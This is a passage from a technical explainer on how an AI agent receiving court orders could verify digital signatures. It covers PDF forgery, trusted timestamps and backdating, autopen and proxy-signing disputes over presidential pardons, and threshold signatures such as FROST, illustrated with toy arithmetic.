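Mainka and colleagues noted a weakness in their own attacks, which left the underlying text different from what the page displayed. When they replaced a font to change an account number on the page, copying the number still produced the original digits. When they used a hidden layer, a search could find the covered words. A suspicious person could expose the forgery this way, but an agent that reads only extracted text would be reading the underlying text from the start.

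A forger who targets an agent therefore doesn't need to alter the file after it is signed. In the example of the litigant's draft, the judge sees a picture of a preservation order, while the text underneath is a deletion order. Without character recognition, the agent's extraction program can't read words in a picture, so it might return only the text underneath. The signature would be valid, the byte range would cover the whole file, and there would be no later change for a viewer to report.

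Two programs may display the same file differently even if neither is malicious. Mladenov and colleagues found that PDF viewers sometimes did this, and warned that parties to a contract might each see different terms. An AI agent and the judge who signed an order could likewise see different text.

### Reading only what the software has verified

The best general defence is to verify first and then read only the verified bytes. For a PDF order with one signature, an agent's software could work like this:

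1. Reject the file if any signature data are missing, if the signed range doesn't start at the first byte, or if the gap contains anything except the signature value.
2. Verify the signature and the certificate.
3. Save a copy that stops where the signed range stops, without the later additions.
4. Take the text of the order from that copy and from nowhere else.

In the example with the appended 500 bytes, step 3 would restore the 10,000-byte file and the agent would read KEEP. The same step would remove misleading annotations and the update that uncovers a shadow document. For XML, the verifying code should pass on the part it has verified, so no other code has to search the file again.

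The software has to make the shortened copy itself. Some viewers in the 2019 study had a button for viewing the signed version, but for certain test files the button opened the forged text with a message that the document had not been changed.

This approach would discard genuine additions, such as a case number that a clerk added to a signed warrant. A form that an official completed after certification would appear blank. If two judges signed, the agent would have to read the version that the last signature covers, then compare it with the version the first judge signed to make sure that both approved the same order. The agent could show later additions to a person as unsigned material, but that person would need time to review them, perhaps while an eight-hour deadline was running.

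Reading only verified bytes also doesn't remove a hidden layer that was in the file when the judge signed. To catch one, the agent would need to turn the page into an image, read the image and compare the result with the extracted text. Recognition errors would cause false alarms, as they did when WarrInt compared scanned warrants. Courts could avoid most of these problems by signing plain text or a very restricted kind of PDF, but they would lose some of the layout and forms they use now.

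None of these steps helps if the verification code is wrong, as Java's was. The operator can test the code with files it ought to reject. Wycheproof covers the cryptography, and the Bochum researchers published their forged PDFs, which some vendors have added to their own tests. Running both sets after every software update would take little effort and would catch old faults reintroduced by a rewrite, though a new kind of forgery could still pass.

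## Timestamps and backdated orders

An agent that reads only the verified part of an order usually finds a date there. The signature protects that date against later changes, but the signer chose it. The file may also contain a signing time, which the software typically takes from the signer's computer, where the clock can be set back. ETSI's *Procedures for Creation and Validation of AdES Digital Signatures* (2024), from the European standards body for telecommunications, calls this time the "claimed signing time" and warns that on its own it is not independent evidence of when the order was signed.

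A false date can make an invalid order look valid. For example, someone might sign an order after the judge has left office, or after a certificate authority has revoked the judge's certificate, but date it earlier.

### How a trusted timestamp works

A trusted timestamp is a signed statement by a third party that certain data existed at a certain time. The usual protocol, known as RFC 3161, comes from Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. Suppose Claire Morel, a judge in Lyon, signs an order to a German cloud company:

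1. Morel's software hashes her signature and sends the hash to a timestamp authority. It can add a nonce, a large random number that it uses only once.
2. The authority checks that the hash has the right length. It should refuse a request that uses a hash function it knows to be weak.
3. The authority puts the hash, the time, a serial number and the nonce into a record called a token. It signs the token with a key that it uses for nothing else.
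4. Morel's software checks the authority's signature and certificate, and makes sure that the hash and nonce match the ones it sent.
5. The software attaches the token to the signed order, in a part of the file that Morel's signature doesn't cover, so the signature still verifies.

The software hashes the signature because a timestamp on the order's text alone would show that the text existed, but not that Morel had signed it. The authority sees only the hash, so it learns nothing about a sealed order. It also can't tell whether the order is genuine, so a forged order can get a valid timestamp.

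Tokens can also help a company that receives two conflicting orders on the same day, although they show only which signature was timestamped first. If each token is accurate to within one second, the company can tell which came first only when their times differ by more than two seconds. A timestamping authority can remove this limit for its own tokens by guaranteeing their sequence.

### An order signed around a revocation

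Suppose Morel's order is dated 1 March. The CA revokes her certificate on 5 March because her signing card is missing. The signature's timestamp is from 9 March, and the company's AI agent checks the order on 10 March.

This file could have come about in two ways. Morel may have signed on 1 March and the court's software may have failed to get a timestamp for eight days, or a thief may have signed on 8 March with the stolen card and set the date to 1 March. Revocation doesn't stop the card from producing signatures that match the public key in the certificate.

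ETSI's standard allows three results:

- **Passed:** the format, the cryptography and the certificate are all in order, and the signature satisfies the verifier's own policy.
- **Failed:** the format or the cryptography is wrong, or there is proof that the certificate was invalid when the signer used it.
- **Indeterminate:** the available information is not enough for either of the other results.

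*Procedures for Creation and Validation of AdES Digital Signatures* (2021), an earlier ETSI draft, gives the calculation. The software finds the earliest time at which the signature provably existed. It starts with the current time, 10 March, and the timestamp moves this back to 9 March. That is still after the revocation, but the signature may have existed for days before anyone timestamped it. The software therefore can't establish whether Morel signed in time or a thief signed, and it returns an indeterminate result.

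Without the timestamp, the earliest certain time stays at 10 March and the result is the same. Other evidence would change it:

| Evidence on 10 March | Signature existed by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp of 9 March on the signature | 9 March | Indeterminate |
| No timestamp | 10 March | Indeterminate |
| Timestamp of 3 March on the signature | 3 March | Passed |
| The company's own reliable record that the order arrived on 4 March | 4 March | Passed |
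| No timestamp, but the verifier's policy accepts the claimed date | 1 March, on the signer's word | Passed |
| Timestamp of 7 March inside the data that the signer signed | 10 March | Failed |

The policy in the fifth row is dangerous because it would let the thief pass the check by typing "1 March". ETSI allows it because people often accept the date on a paper document as initial evidence of when somebody signed it, but whoever sets up an agent should make sure its software doesn't accept claimed dates as proof of signing time. The fourth row is an easy precaution, since a company can get its own timestamp for every order as soon as it arrives.

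An agent shouldn't treat an indeterminate result as proof of forgery. If the court finds a timestamp from 2 March in its records, a second check will pass. Otherwise the agent can ask the court whether Morel made the order and, if she did, whether she can sign it again with a new certificate. A suspended certificate, like those on the Estonian cards in November 2017, also gives an indeterminate result unless there is proof that the signature predates the suspension.

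A forged order can also pass, as it would if the thief took the card on 2 March and got a timestamp on 3 March. Adams and colleagues note that a verifier's policy can give signers a fixed period to report a stolen key, and that a signature may not be certain until the period ends. A company with eight hours to answer an emergency e-Evidence order can't wait if that period lasts several days.

### The earliest time a signature could exist

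A timestamp shows that a signature was made before a certain time, but not how long before. An official about to leave office could sign a stack of orders dated over the next few months, and an aide could get a timestamp for each order on its date. If the official signed with a national ID card, whose certificate remains valid after its holder changes jobs, the checks would pass.

The signer can establish the earliest time an order could have been signed by including something nobody could have known before then, such as a number that a public service draws at random every minute. If Morel's signed order contains the number for 10:00 on 1 March, she can't have signed it before 10:00 that day. ETSI's standard provides for a similar method, the content timestamp, which is a token the signer gets before signing and includes in the signed data. Nobody could have predicted the timestamping authority's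 signature on the token, so the signer must have signed later. If Morel's content timestamp is from 10:00 and the timestamp on her signature is from 10:05, she signed within those five minutes.

A random number alone would not stop backdating, because on 8 March the thief could look up the number for 1 March. The verifier must require proof of both the earliest and the latest time the signature could have been made, since a thief has no reason to include a content timestamp that would prove the signature was late.

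### WoSign's backdated certificates

From 1 January 2016, industry rules banned new certificates that used the weak hash function SHA-1. According to The Register (2016), Mozilla's engineers found that the Chinese certificate authority (CA) WoSign and StartCom, a CA it had bought, issued such certificates for websites after the ban and backdated them. The CA itself writes the date that a browser checks in a certificate.

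Google (2016) traces the investigation to 17 August 2016, when GitHub's security team reported that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission. Mozilla then listed three certificates dated December 2015 that contained timestamps from after 1 January 2016. These timestamps come from public logs of new certificates, and a CA can put them into a certificate before signing it, so WoSign can't have signed the three certificates in December 2015. A content timestamp in an order likewise shows that the order was signed after the timestamp was issued.

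WoSign first denied the backdating and then admitted to backdating 64 certificates, according to the PKI Consortium (2016). It blamed software bugs for some of them, but Google reports that the investigation found WoSign had broken the rules intentionally. Mozilla (2016) announced several measures that October, including blocking the backdated certificates and refusing further audits by Ernst & Young Hong Kong.

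A CA that issues certificates to judges could cheat in the same way. It also sets the revocation dates, so it could make a genuine order look doubtful by claiming to have revoked the judge's certificate a week earlier than it did. A company that had saved the CA's signed response about the certificate's status from the day the order arrived could show that the CA had reported the certificate as valid that day.

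### The South Korean martial law document

Officials can also backdate a document with their own signatures. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on 3 December 2024. Three days later his secretary, Kang Eui-gu, drafted a cover for the proclamation and collected the signatures of Yoon, the prime minister and the defence minister. In August 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month prison sentence for Kang (The Korea Times, 2026). The court found that he had wanted to make the proclamation look procedurally legitimate and knew that the signing date differed from the date he drafted the document. The former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, testified that around 8 December he had asked Kang to destroy the document because it had been signed after the fact (Financial News, 2025).

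Digital signatures alone would not have exposed this, because the right people signed and their certificates would have passed a validity check for either date. ETSI's standard could help by letting a verifier set the longest acceptable gap between the claimed signing time and the timestamp. With a limit of one day, a document that claimed 3 December but had a timestamp from 6 December would be indeterminate. The verifier would also have to require a timestamp, or the officials could leave it out. Such a rule would sometimes delay a genuine order, for example if a judge signed while offline.

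### When the timestamp authority is dishonest

A dishonest timestamp authority, or a thief with its key, could issue a token today that gives the time as 1 March. Adams and colleagues warn that once a key is stolen, nobody can trust any token signed with it, including the genuine ones. A record of all the tokens issued may help separate genuine tokens from backdated ones, but a dishonest authority could falsify its own record. Getting tokens from two authorities is safer, because a backdater would have to compromise both.

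Linked timestamps make it harder for a single authority to cheat, because it calculates each new link from the previous one and publishes a link at intervals, for example in a newspaper. Stuart Haber and Wakefield Stornetta worked on this approach, and Adams and colleagues list their patents from 1992 onwards.

In a toy version, each link is twice the previous link plus the document's hash, keeping the remainder on division by 33. Suppose the last link in February is 5, and three documents arrive on 1 March with hashes of 4 (the order KEEP), 7 and 20:

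- The honest links are 14, 2 and 24, and the authority publishes 24.
- On 9 March the authority tries to insert the order DELETE, whose hash is 18, after KEEP. The links become 14, 13, 0 and 20.

The last link no longer matches the one published in the newspaper, and later customers hold tokens that don't match the new chain. With a real hash function, the authority could not practically find a false document that produced the published link.

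Even with linking, a timestamping authority could rewrite links added since its last publication if no customer had received a token for them. It could also delay a document and give it a later time than it should have. The published links protect a recipient only if somebody compares them with the tokens.

### Checking an order years later

Suppose the company deletes a customer's files on a valid order from Morel in March 2026, and the customer sues in 2035. By then her certificate will have expired, and the CA may have closed. IDM's *How Revocation effects long term validation of eSignatures* gives the example of a PDF signed 20 years ago by Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Nobody can now find out whether a CA later revoked the certificate used to sign it.

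Long-term validation means saving this evidence while it is still available. The company stores the certificates up to the trust anchor and the revocation data with the signed order. It then gets an archive timestamp, which covers the whole collection. An example adapted from ETSI's draft shows how this works:

1. **March 2026:** Morel signs the order, and her software gets a timestamp for the signature.
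2. **2027:** The company stores the evidence and gets an archive timestamp from another authority.
3. **2029:** The certificate of the authority that issued Morel's timestamp expires.
4. **2031:** A higher authority revokes the certificate of the CA that certified Morel.
5. **2035:** The company's software checks the order.

The software starts with the archive timestamp, which is still valid and shows that all the evidence existed in 2027. The certificate behind the timestamp on Morel's signature was still valid that year, so the software can rely on that timestamp, which shows that her signature existed in March 2026. The CA's certificate was not revoked until 2031, so the order passes. Without the archive timestamp, the result would be indeterminate, because a timestamp on the signature alone protects against revocation of Morel's certificate but not of the CA's.

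Before the latest archive timestamp's certificate expires or its algorithms become weak, the company has to get a new timestamp that covers everything, including the older timestamps. If forgers learn to defeat a hash function in 2033, an archive timestamp made with a stronger function in 2032 will still protect the order, but one made in 2034 would prove much less, because a forger could have made the file in 2033. Orders signed with today's algorithms will need timestamps made with stronger algorithms before large quantum computers exist.

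Officials may not save this evidence by default. According to IDM, Adobe Acrobat users have to turn on the setting that stores revocation data and choose a timestamp server. A company that depends on an order should therefore collect the evidence itself when the order arrives.

Some states also require CAs to keep revocation information available. The Swiss Federal Council's *Electronic signatures* (2025) announced a rule, approved that August, that information about a revoked certificate must stay online for at least 11 years. If the 11 years run from the revocation, information about a certificate revoked on 5 March 2026 would be available until at least March 2037. It would show when the CA revoked the certificate, but a court would still need a timestamp or other evidence to know whether the judge had signed by then.

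## Autopens, clerks and shared credentials

A timestamp can show when somebody used Judge Morel's signing key, but that person may have been her clerk. Officials have let other people sign for them for centuries, and the law usually accepts this. A signature on an order is therefore often evidence that an office followed its procedure, and sometimes only that someone there had access to the signing tool.

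The most public argument about proxy signing, or signing on another person's behalf, concerns the autopen, a machine that uses a robotic arm to copy a person's signature. In December 2025 President Trump declared that documents signed by autopen under his predecessor, Joe Biden, were void. Digital signatures, like these ink ones, raise the questions of whether the named person controlled the signing tool and whether that person meant to sign.

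### Signing by another's hand

The US Justice Department's *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2005) traces the history of signing through another person. Under English and American common law, people could sign a document by telling someone else to write their name on it. In 1701 an English judge held that a man could orally authorise another person to endorse a bill of exchange in his name, with the same effect as if he had done it himself. For deeds and other sealed documents, the helper needed authority under seal, unless the person being signed for was present and gave the instruction.

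In 1824 Attorney General William Wirt decided that a Treasury Secretary who was too ill to write normally could sign with a stamp, if the secretary kept the stamp himself and either applied it or had somebody apply it in his presence. Wirt assumed that the secretary could see what was happening, so nobody could swap one paper for another. He also said that deputies signed most court records in the clerk's name, under a general verbal authority.

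By 1917 the official no longer had to watch his signature being applied. The acting attorney general allowed the Farm Loan Commissioner to have his signature engraved on bonds at the Bureau of Engraving and Printing. The commissioner had to identify the bonds "by number or other description", adopt the signature as his own, and satisfy himself before the bonds went out that the certificate on them was true. The signature had to be his "conscious and deliberate act".

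The 2005 opinion applied this reasoning to Acts of Congress. The Constitution requires the president to sign a bill he approves, and the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that he may direct a subordinate to affix his signature, for example by autopen, but may not delegate the decision to approve the bill. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Does "Sign" Mean?*, a law blog post, discusses President Obama's plan to have a bill signed this way while he was abroad. Blackman (2011), in *In sum, the President's use of the auto-pen*, pointed to an article that disagreed with the opinion and called it unconstitutional for a machine or another person to sign a bill outside the president's presence.

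The disagreement about presence matters for evidence as well as law. Wirt's secretary could see each paper, so he could check for false ones himself. When the president is in another country, only an instruction links him to the signature, and somebody has to be able to show later that he gave it.

### Pardons that need no signature

The Constitution requires a signature on bills but doesn't mention one for pardons. Sherman and Jacobson (2025) quote a 1929 Justice Department memo in *Are Biden pardons 'void' because he used an autopen?*, a fact-check for PolitiFact. The memo's author thought a pardon could carry a facsimile of the president's signature if the official in charge of the records certified that the president had issued or directed it. In the 1800s, the secretary of state or his staff often signed pardons in the president's name, including some of Abraham Lincoln's.

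A 2024 ruling by the Fourth Circuit appeals court went further, saying that a written document "undoubtedly" isn't required for a commutation. James Rosemond, who was serving several life sentences, argued that Trump had commuted them in a phone call near the end of his first term. Trump had told the former football player Jim Brown and his wife that he wanted to commute the sentences, and the Browns said they had also heard him tell people in the room that he wanted Rosemond "home for Christmas". Trump signed written warrants for 193 other people but not for Rosemond, according to Law360. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Remarks to Jim Brown Had No Impact on Felon's Sentence* (2024) reports that the court found the call had not shortened Rosemond's sentences.

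Under the ruling, a prison that receives no document can't be certain that the president hasn't commuted a sentence, and a reliable report of his words may describe only a wish to do so. In practice, the prison, or an AI agent handling its releases, would have to wait for a warrant or ask the White House. The 193 written warrants suggest that this would nearly always give the right answer.

### The dispute over President Biden's pardons

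Just before leaving office in January 2025, Biden pardoned, among others, Anthony Fauci, the former head of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, and members of the House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. In March 2025 Trump called the committee members' pardons void because they were signed by autopen, and also claimed that Biden "did not know anything about them". Only the second claim is a serious legal challenge.

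The argument about the autopen began when the Oversight Project, part of the conservative Heritage Foundation, collected documents bearing Biden's signature and reported that all but one had the same autopen signature. The National Archives told the fact-checking site Snopes that the White House supplies one sample signature at the start of each administration, and the Federal Register prints an image of it on every presidential document. Identical signatures there are therefore not evidence of how any president signed the originals. The Federal Register's practice explains some of the matches, but not those on the pardons themselves, which the Oversight Project also posted.

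In June 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general and the White House counsel to investigate whether aides had used the autopen to hide Biden's cognitive decline. Biden told *The New York Times* that he had granted all the end-of-term clemency orally and that staff used the machine because so many people were involved. *No, Donald Trump can't unilaterally revoke Biden 'autopen' pardons* (Jacobson, 2025) quotes him as saying, "I made every decision." Biden and his aides said that for the largest batches he had approved the criteria, not each name.

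That detail is a harder case than the autopen. The 1917 opinion let an official authorise signatures on bonds he had identified by description, and "every prisoner who meets these criteria" is a description too. But someone still has to decide which prisoners meet the criteria, and that may be part of the decision a president can't delegate.

The documentary evidence is incomplete. The Dallas Express quoted an email that Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, reportedly sent at 10:31 p.m. on 19 January 2025, approving the use of the autopen for a list of pardons that included Fauci's. The email is good evidence that the approval came from Zients's account, but weaker evidence that Biden had decided to grant each pardon, because it doesn't come from him.

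Republicans on the House Oversight Committee published a report on the matter in October 2025. According to *Ignore Fauci's Pardon*, a newsletter post by The Ops Desk that calls for prosecutors to look past the pardon, the report found large gaps in the chain of custody of the binder that should have recorded Biden's decisions. It also found that staff often failed to write down his approvals, including approvals to use the autopen. Democrats on the committee replied that former aides had testified that Biden authorised the pardons. Both accounts can be true, since a president can make a decision that nobody records properly.

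On 2 December 2025 Trump declared on Truth Social, his social network, that all documents signed by autopen under Biden, including executive orders, contracts and pardons, were "null, void, and of no further force or effect". Lawyers Jacobson consulted said a president can't cancel a predecessor's pardons this way. To test the declaration, the government would have to arrest or prosecute someone Biden had pardoned, who could ask a judge to dismiss the case. Brian Kalt, a law professor at Michigan State University, said the Justice Department would then have to prove that Biden had not authorised the pardon.

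An AI agent keeping a prison's records could easily have confirmed that Trump had posted the declaration, but his power to cancel the pardons was doubtful. The agent couldn't have told from the signatures whether Biden had granted the pardons, though nobody seriously doubted his power to do so.

### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

Reports conflicted in March 2026 over whether the criminal inquiry into autopen use by Biden and his aides had closed. A source told CBS News that federal prosecutors in Washington had closed it because they could not find "a legal hook" (*Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed*). Rabinowitz and Reid (2026), in *Justice Department autopen investigation isn't over yet, official says*, quoted a senior official on 5 March as saying that prosecutors were still examining whether aides had used the autopen beyond what Biden authorised, but that Biden himself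 was not under investigation. Neither report named its source, so it is unclear which was right. The official declined to say which criminal statute might apply, which fits the CBS account that prosecutors could not find a legal basis for the case.

The declaration had no visible effect either. In June, Green complained in *How Bulletproof Are Joe Biden's Pardons?* (2026), an opinion article hostile to the pardons, that nobody had been rearrested and no court had considered the matter. On 29 July Trump said that he respected Fauci's pardon. He still doubted that Biden had signed it but acknowledged that this would be hard to prove (Townhall, *Trump Just Said What He Will Do About Biden's Autopen Pardon*, 2026). The same day, James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, called for any action without clear authorisation to be treated as void (*Chairman Comer Statement on Dr. Fauci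 Pleading the Fifth*, 2026). In November, RadarOnline's *Joe Biden Reveals He Rushed to Pardon Dr. Fauci* (2026) reported that Biden had repeated in a memoir that he chose to pardon Fauci after long talks with his staff. By then no court appears to have ruled on the declaration, and the pardons still stood in practice.

The two camps disagree less about the autopen than about what should happen when the records are poor. The Ops Desk accepts that an autopen pardon is valid if the president made the decision, and the official who spoke to Rabinowitz and Reid said much the same. In cases with poor records, Comer would void an action unless somebody can show clear authorisation, while Kalt expects courts to uphold a pardon unless the government can show that authorisation was missing.

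Whoever configures an AI agent has to make a similar choice. Under Comer's rule, the agent would reject many genuine orders from badly organised offices. Under Kalt's, it would obey an aide who had access to the machine, unless somebody objected in time. Kalt's rule suits pardons, because people who receive them have good reason to rely on them. It is riskier for orders to delete data, because a later objection can't undo the deletion.

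### Questions about President Trump's signatures

Trump's signatures raised the same questions in 2025. In March he told reporters he had not signed his proclamation under the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that the government was using to deport Venezuelans. The White House said he had signed it and had been talking about the original law. The signature printed in the Federal Register doesn't show whether he signed, because it is the stock image.

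In November 2025 the Justice Department posted several of Trump's pardons online with identical signatures. After people noticed, the department replaced them with versions in which the signatures differed, blamed a technical error, and said Trump had signed each pardon by hand. Nobody writes their name exactly the same way twice, so the first set must have included copies of a single signature, though the signatures on the original pardons may have been different.

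Either explanation would leave the documents valid under the 2005 opinion if Trump made the decisions. Some people think Biden's pardons are void because the signatures were copied, and they would have to say the same of Trump's if a machine had signed them. The evidence about the decisions differs in one respect, because Trump was in office and could confirm his pardons at any time, while after January 2025 Biden could only say what he had decided earlier.

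### Shared logins in the courts

Courts have allowed digital proxy signing for more than twenty years. In CM/ECF, the federal filing system, a lawyer's login serves as the signature, and the system's designers expected the lawyer's staff and associates to use that login. *Electronic Filing and the Demise of the Original Signature*, an American Bankruptcy Institute article by a court clerk, reports that most courts' rules treated any use of the login as the lawyer's signature, even when another authorised person filed the document.

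The same clerk thought forged signatures were very unlikely in documents that users sign and file through the system, because a login "clearly identifies the user". But a login identifies only the account. If a lawyer and four assistants know the password, the court's log shows only that one of the five filed the document. The rule establishes who is responsible for the filing, which is usually what the court needs, but not who submitted it.

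Under the Central District of California's *FAQs*, lawyers may share their account information with staff authorised to help them file, but may not lend it to another lawyer. The system can't enforce that distinction, because a password works for anyone who has it. The court recommends that lawyers change their password if they suspect misuse.

The article also draws on a 2003 survey of bankruptcy court clerks:

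| Finding | Courts |
|---|---|
| Had dealt with an alleged forged signature on a court document | 17 of 37 |
| Refused filings without original signatures | 15 of 37 |
| Made electronic filers certify that they held a properly signed original | 15 of 30 |
| Required a separate declaration with original signatures | 11 of 27 |

These figures are old, and the first row counts allegations, so it can't show how common forgery was. Typically, debtors complained that a spouse or their own lawyer had forged their signature on a bankruptcy petition, as several told the author. A filer's login doesn't protect against this, because the person with the login may be the forger. Some government trustees therefore began asking debtors, at the meeting that follows every petition, to confirm on the record that they had reviewed the documents filed in their names.

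Court staff also enter orders for judges, which is one reason to check who made a docket entry and what type it is. In October 2026 federal prosecutors in Washington filed an amended criminal complaint against two former FBI officials in the middle of the night. Such a complaint needs a judge's finding of probable cause, which this one lacked. Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui struck it from the record the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hunter Biden laptop drama resurfaces as judge scolds prosecutors* (2026). An agent that looked up the case that morning could have found the complaint on the court's own system and assumed a judge had approved it.

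### Cards, PINs and keys on a server

A signing card is harder to share than a password because only one person can hold it at a time, but an official can still give an assistant both the card and its PIN. A PIV card requires the PIN for every signature, but the assistant can enter it. Recipients can't distinguish the assistant's signatures from the official's own, which is probably why public figures on how often officials lend their cards are hard to find.

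Replacing the PIN with a fingerprint reader would make the credential harder to lend, because the official would have to be in the room. That would restore something close to Wirt's condition of 1824, although the official could still give a fingerprint without reading the order.

Many newer signing services keep the private key in tamper-resistant hardware on a provider's server. To sign an order, the official's software sends the order's hash to the provider, which asks the official to approve, typically on a phone. The hardware then signs the hash. Although the official cannot lend the key, an assistant can still sign if the official lends them the phone or reads them a one-time code over a call.

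The design of the approval step matters a lot. Suppose Judge Morel approves the order KEEP, whose toy hash was 4, and an intruder on the provider's system replaces it with DELETE, whose hash was 18.

- In the weaker design, Morel's login unlocks her key for a while, and the hardware signs whatever hash arrives. It signs 18, and the deletion order verifies as hers.
- In the stronger design, her approval applies only to the hash 4, and the hardware itself checks this before signing. It refuses to sign 18.

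European standards for server signing treat the second design as the higher level of assurance. It still depends on Morel's phone to show her the right document, much as a card depends on the computer to send it the right digest.

A provider can also log every use of the key, which a card does not do. If the court gives the clerk a separate login, the log can show that the clerk approved the signature, and the court can cut off that login the day the clerk leaves. But an intruder who controls a provider might sign as every judge whose key it holds, while a thief who steals one card can sign as only one judge. The free signing service in the 2021 court-orders bill would have carried this risk for many courts at once.

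Some commercial e-signing services don't give signers their own keys. The company signs the finished file with its own key and attaches a page listing who clicked "sign" and when. A recipient who verifies the file can confirm that the company vouches for its log. As with a Chinese institution's seal, the cryptographic signature doesn't identify the person who acted.

### Naming the delegate and recording the decision

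Suppose Maria Ortiz, the deputy administrator who signs her agency's notices, is travelling and wants her assistant, Daniel Kim, to sign one for her. If she lends him her card, the recipient sees only her name. She has three better options.

Kim could sign with his own card, in his own name, "for Maria Ortiz". The recipient would know whose card signed, and Ortiz would not have to lend Kim hers. But the recipient would need proof that Kim had authority, such as a delegation signed by Ortiz that covers one kind of notice for two weeks. The law may also prevent this. In the early 1800s most courts held that a document was void if an agent signed it in his own name, even when the person he worked for clearly meant to be bound by it. An office that wants assistants to sign as themselves should first check that its rules allow it.

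Alternatively, the signature could carry both names. In 1827 an Illinois court said that an agent signing a deed for somebody else usually wrote the principal's name and then his own, as agent. In 1918 the attorney general accepted a facsimile of a naval bureau chief's signature on orders and vouchers if authorised officers initialled it. The digital counterpart is GSA's delegated certificate for Federal Register documents, which identifies both the official and the employee who holds the key. Most software hides the employee's identifier, but a program that reads the certificate directly can easily find it, so an AI agent might be more likely to see it than a person looking at a screen.

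Neither option shows that Ortiz decided anything. For that, her agency would need a record, made at the time, of who approved the notice, when they did so, and the hash of the exact text. A record that Kim writes is only as reliable as Kim, so Ortiz should approve it herself, perhaps with a signature from her phone. A trusted timestamp would stop anyone from creating the record after a dispute had begun.

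| Remedy | What the recipient can learn | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate signs as themselves | Whose credential signed | The recipient can't confirm the delegation, or the law requires the official's name |
| The signature names both people | Whose authority and whose credential | Software hides the delegate, and the approval stays inside the office |
| The official signs a record of the decision | Who approved which text, and when | The office keeps the record confidential, or the official approves without reading |

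If Ortiz can sign a record from her phone, she could often just sign the notice. The record is more useful for large batches, which was Biden's reason for using the autopen. Staff could hash a thousand pardon warrants and put the hashes in a list, and the president could sign the list once. Each recipient would get their own warrant, the list and the signature, and could check that their warrant's hash was on the list. If an aide added a warrant afterwards, its hash would be missing from the signed list. The president would still have to read a thousand names or trust the staff who chose them, but nobody could later dispute which warrants the list covered.

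## Joint signatures by courts, boards and councils

A president can sign a list of pardons alone, but a court of nine judges usually needs five of them to agree. One judge's valid signature on the court's order, or the court's electronic seal, doesn't show how the other judges voted. The judges can show their agreement by signing separately, by producing one signature that identifies everyone who took part, or by sharing a key that works only when enough of them cooperate.

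### Separate signatures and multi-signatures

Separate signatures need no new technology. Each judge signs the same file in turn, as officials do when several US agencies issue a rule together. An AI agent at a cloud company would verify every signature, confirm that all the signers approved the same text, check each signer against a list of the court's current members, and make sure that at least five different members signed.

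A multi-signature combines the members' signatures into one. On the toy curve from the Chinese seal example, the starting point G is (5, 1) and the multiples of G repeat after 19 steps. Judge Ames has the private key 3 and the public key 3G = (10, 6). Judge Cole has the private key 5 and the public key 5G = (9, 16). Their public keys add up to 8G = (13, 7), and the judges can jointly produce a signature that verifies against this sum without sharing their private keys with each other. The file lists the signers, and the recipient adds up their public keys. If somebody adds a third judge to the list, the sum changes and the check fails.

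Adding keys can let a dishonest member sign for the others. Cole could wait for Ames to publish her key, 3G, and then publish 5G − 3G = (6, 3) as his own. The sum would be 5G, whose private key he knows, so he could sign for both of them. With keys of realistic size, he wouldn't know the private key for (6, 3), so a certificate authority would catch him if it made every judge prove possession of the private key.

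With a threshold signature, the whole court has only one public key. Each member holds a share of the private key, and a set number of members can sign together using their shares.

| | Separate signatures | Multi-signature | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient learns | Who signed | Who signed | That enough shares took part |
| What the recipient needs | Members' keys and the voting rule | Members' keys, the voting rule and software that combines keys | The court's public key |
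| When a member leaves | The recipient updates its list | The recipient updates its list | Nothing changes for the recipient if the court renews the shares |

### Splitting a key among three judges

Suppose a panel of three judges, Ames, Boyd and Cole, needs two votes. Its private key is 7, so its public key is 7G = (0, 6). To split the key, a dealer draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by a secret random amount, here 5, at each step. All sums keep remainders on division by 19:

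- Ames's share is 7 + 5 = 12.
- Boyd's share is 7 + 10 = 17.
- Cole's share is 7 + 15 = 22, which leaves 3.

Two points determine a line, so any two judges can use their shares to find where it starts, which is the key. The line rises by 5 between Ames's share and Boyd's, so they subtract 5 from 12 to get 7. A single share reveals nothing about the key, because each of the 19 possible keys has a line that starts there and passes through that share. A court that needs five votes would use a curve that five points determine.

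Ames and Cole can also recover the key by multiplying their shares by fixed weights and adding the results. For this pair the weights are 11 and 9. They depend only on the judges' positions on the line and are not secret. The sum is 11 × 12 + 9 × 3 = 159, which leaves a remainder of 7. But whoever does this sum learns the key and could sign alone from then on.

### Signing without assembling the key

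FROST, a protocol that Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify as RFC 9591, avoids that step. The judges send their contributions to a coordinator, who needs no secret information. Suppose Ames and Cole want to sign the order KEEP, whose toy hash was 4. In simplified form:

1. Ames picks a secret one-time number, 2, and sends the point 2G = (6, 3). Cole picks 6 and sends 6G = (16, 13).
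2. The coordinator adds the points to get 8G = (13, 7). Everyone adds the order's hash to the first coordinate: 4 + 13 = 17. This number is the challenge.
3. Ames multiplies the challenge, her weight and her share, and adds her one-time number: 17 × 11 × 12 + 2, which leaves 4. Cole computes 17 × 9 × 3 + 6, which leaves 9.
4. The coordinator adds 4 and 9. The signature is the point (13, 7) with the number 13.
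5. The recipient computes 13G = (16, 4). It then adds 17 copies of the court's public key to (13, 7) and also gets (16, 4), so the signature verifies.

If a forger changes the order to DELETE, whose hash is 18, the challenge becomes 12, the last sum is (10, 11), and the check fails. Ames and Boyd could have made an equally valid signature, and the recipient couldn't tell which pair had signed.

In the full protocol, each judge uses two one-time numbers. The judge multiplies one of them by a factor calculated from the message and everyone's points, so an attacker can't combine answers from several signing sessions into a signature on another order. A judge must never use the same one-time numbers twice, because the other participants could then work out that judge's share.

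Some versions of FROST produce signatures that software for Ed25519, a widely used signature algorithm, can already verify. But Connolly and colleagues note that FROST would not withstand a quantum computer, and that signing stalls if any chosen participant sends a bad answer or none. The coordinator can identify who sent a bad answer and start again with somebody else. Connolly and colleagues do not prescribe how to create the shares. If a dealer makes them, as in the example, the court must trust the dealer to delete the key afterwards. The members can instead generate the shares jointly, so nobody ever holds the whole key.

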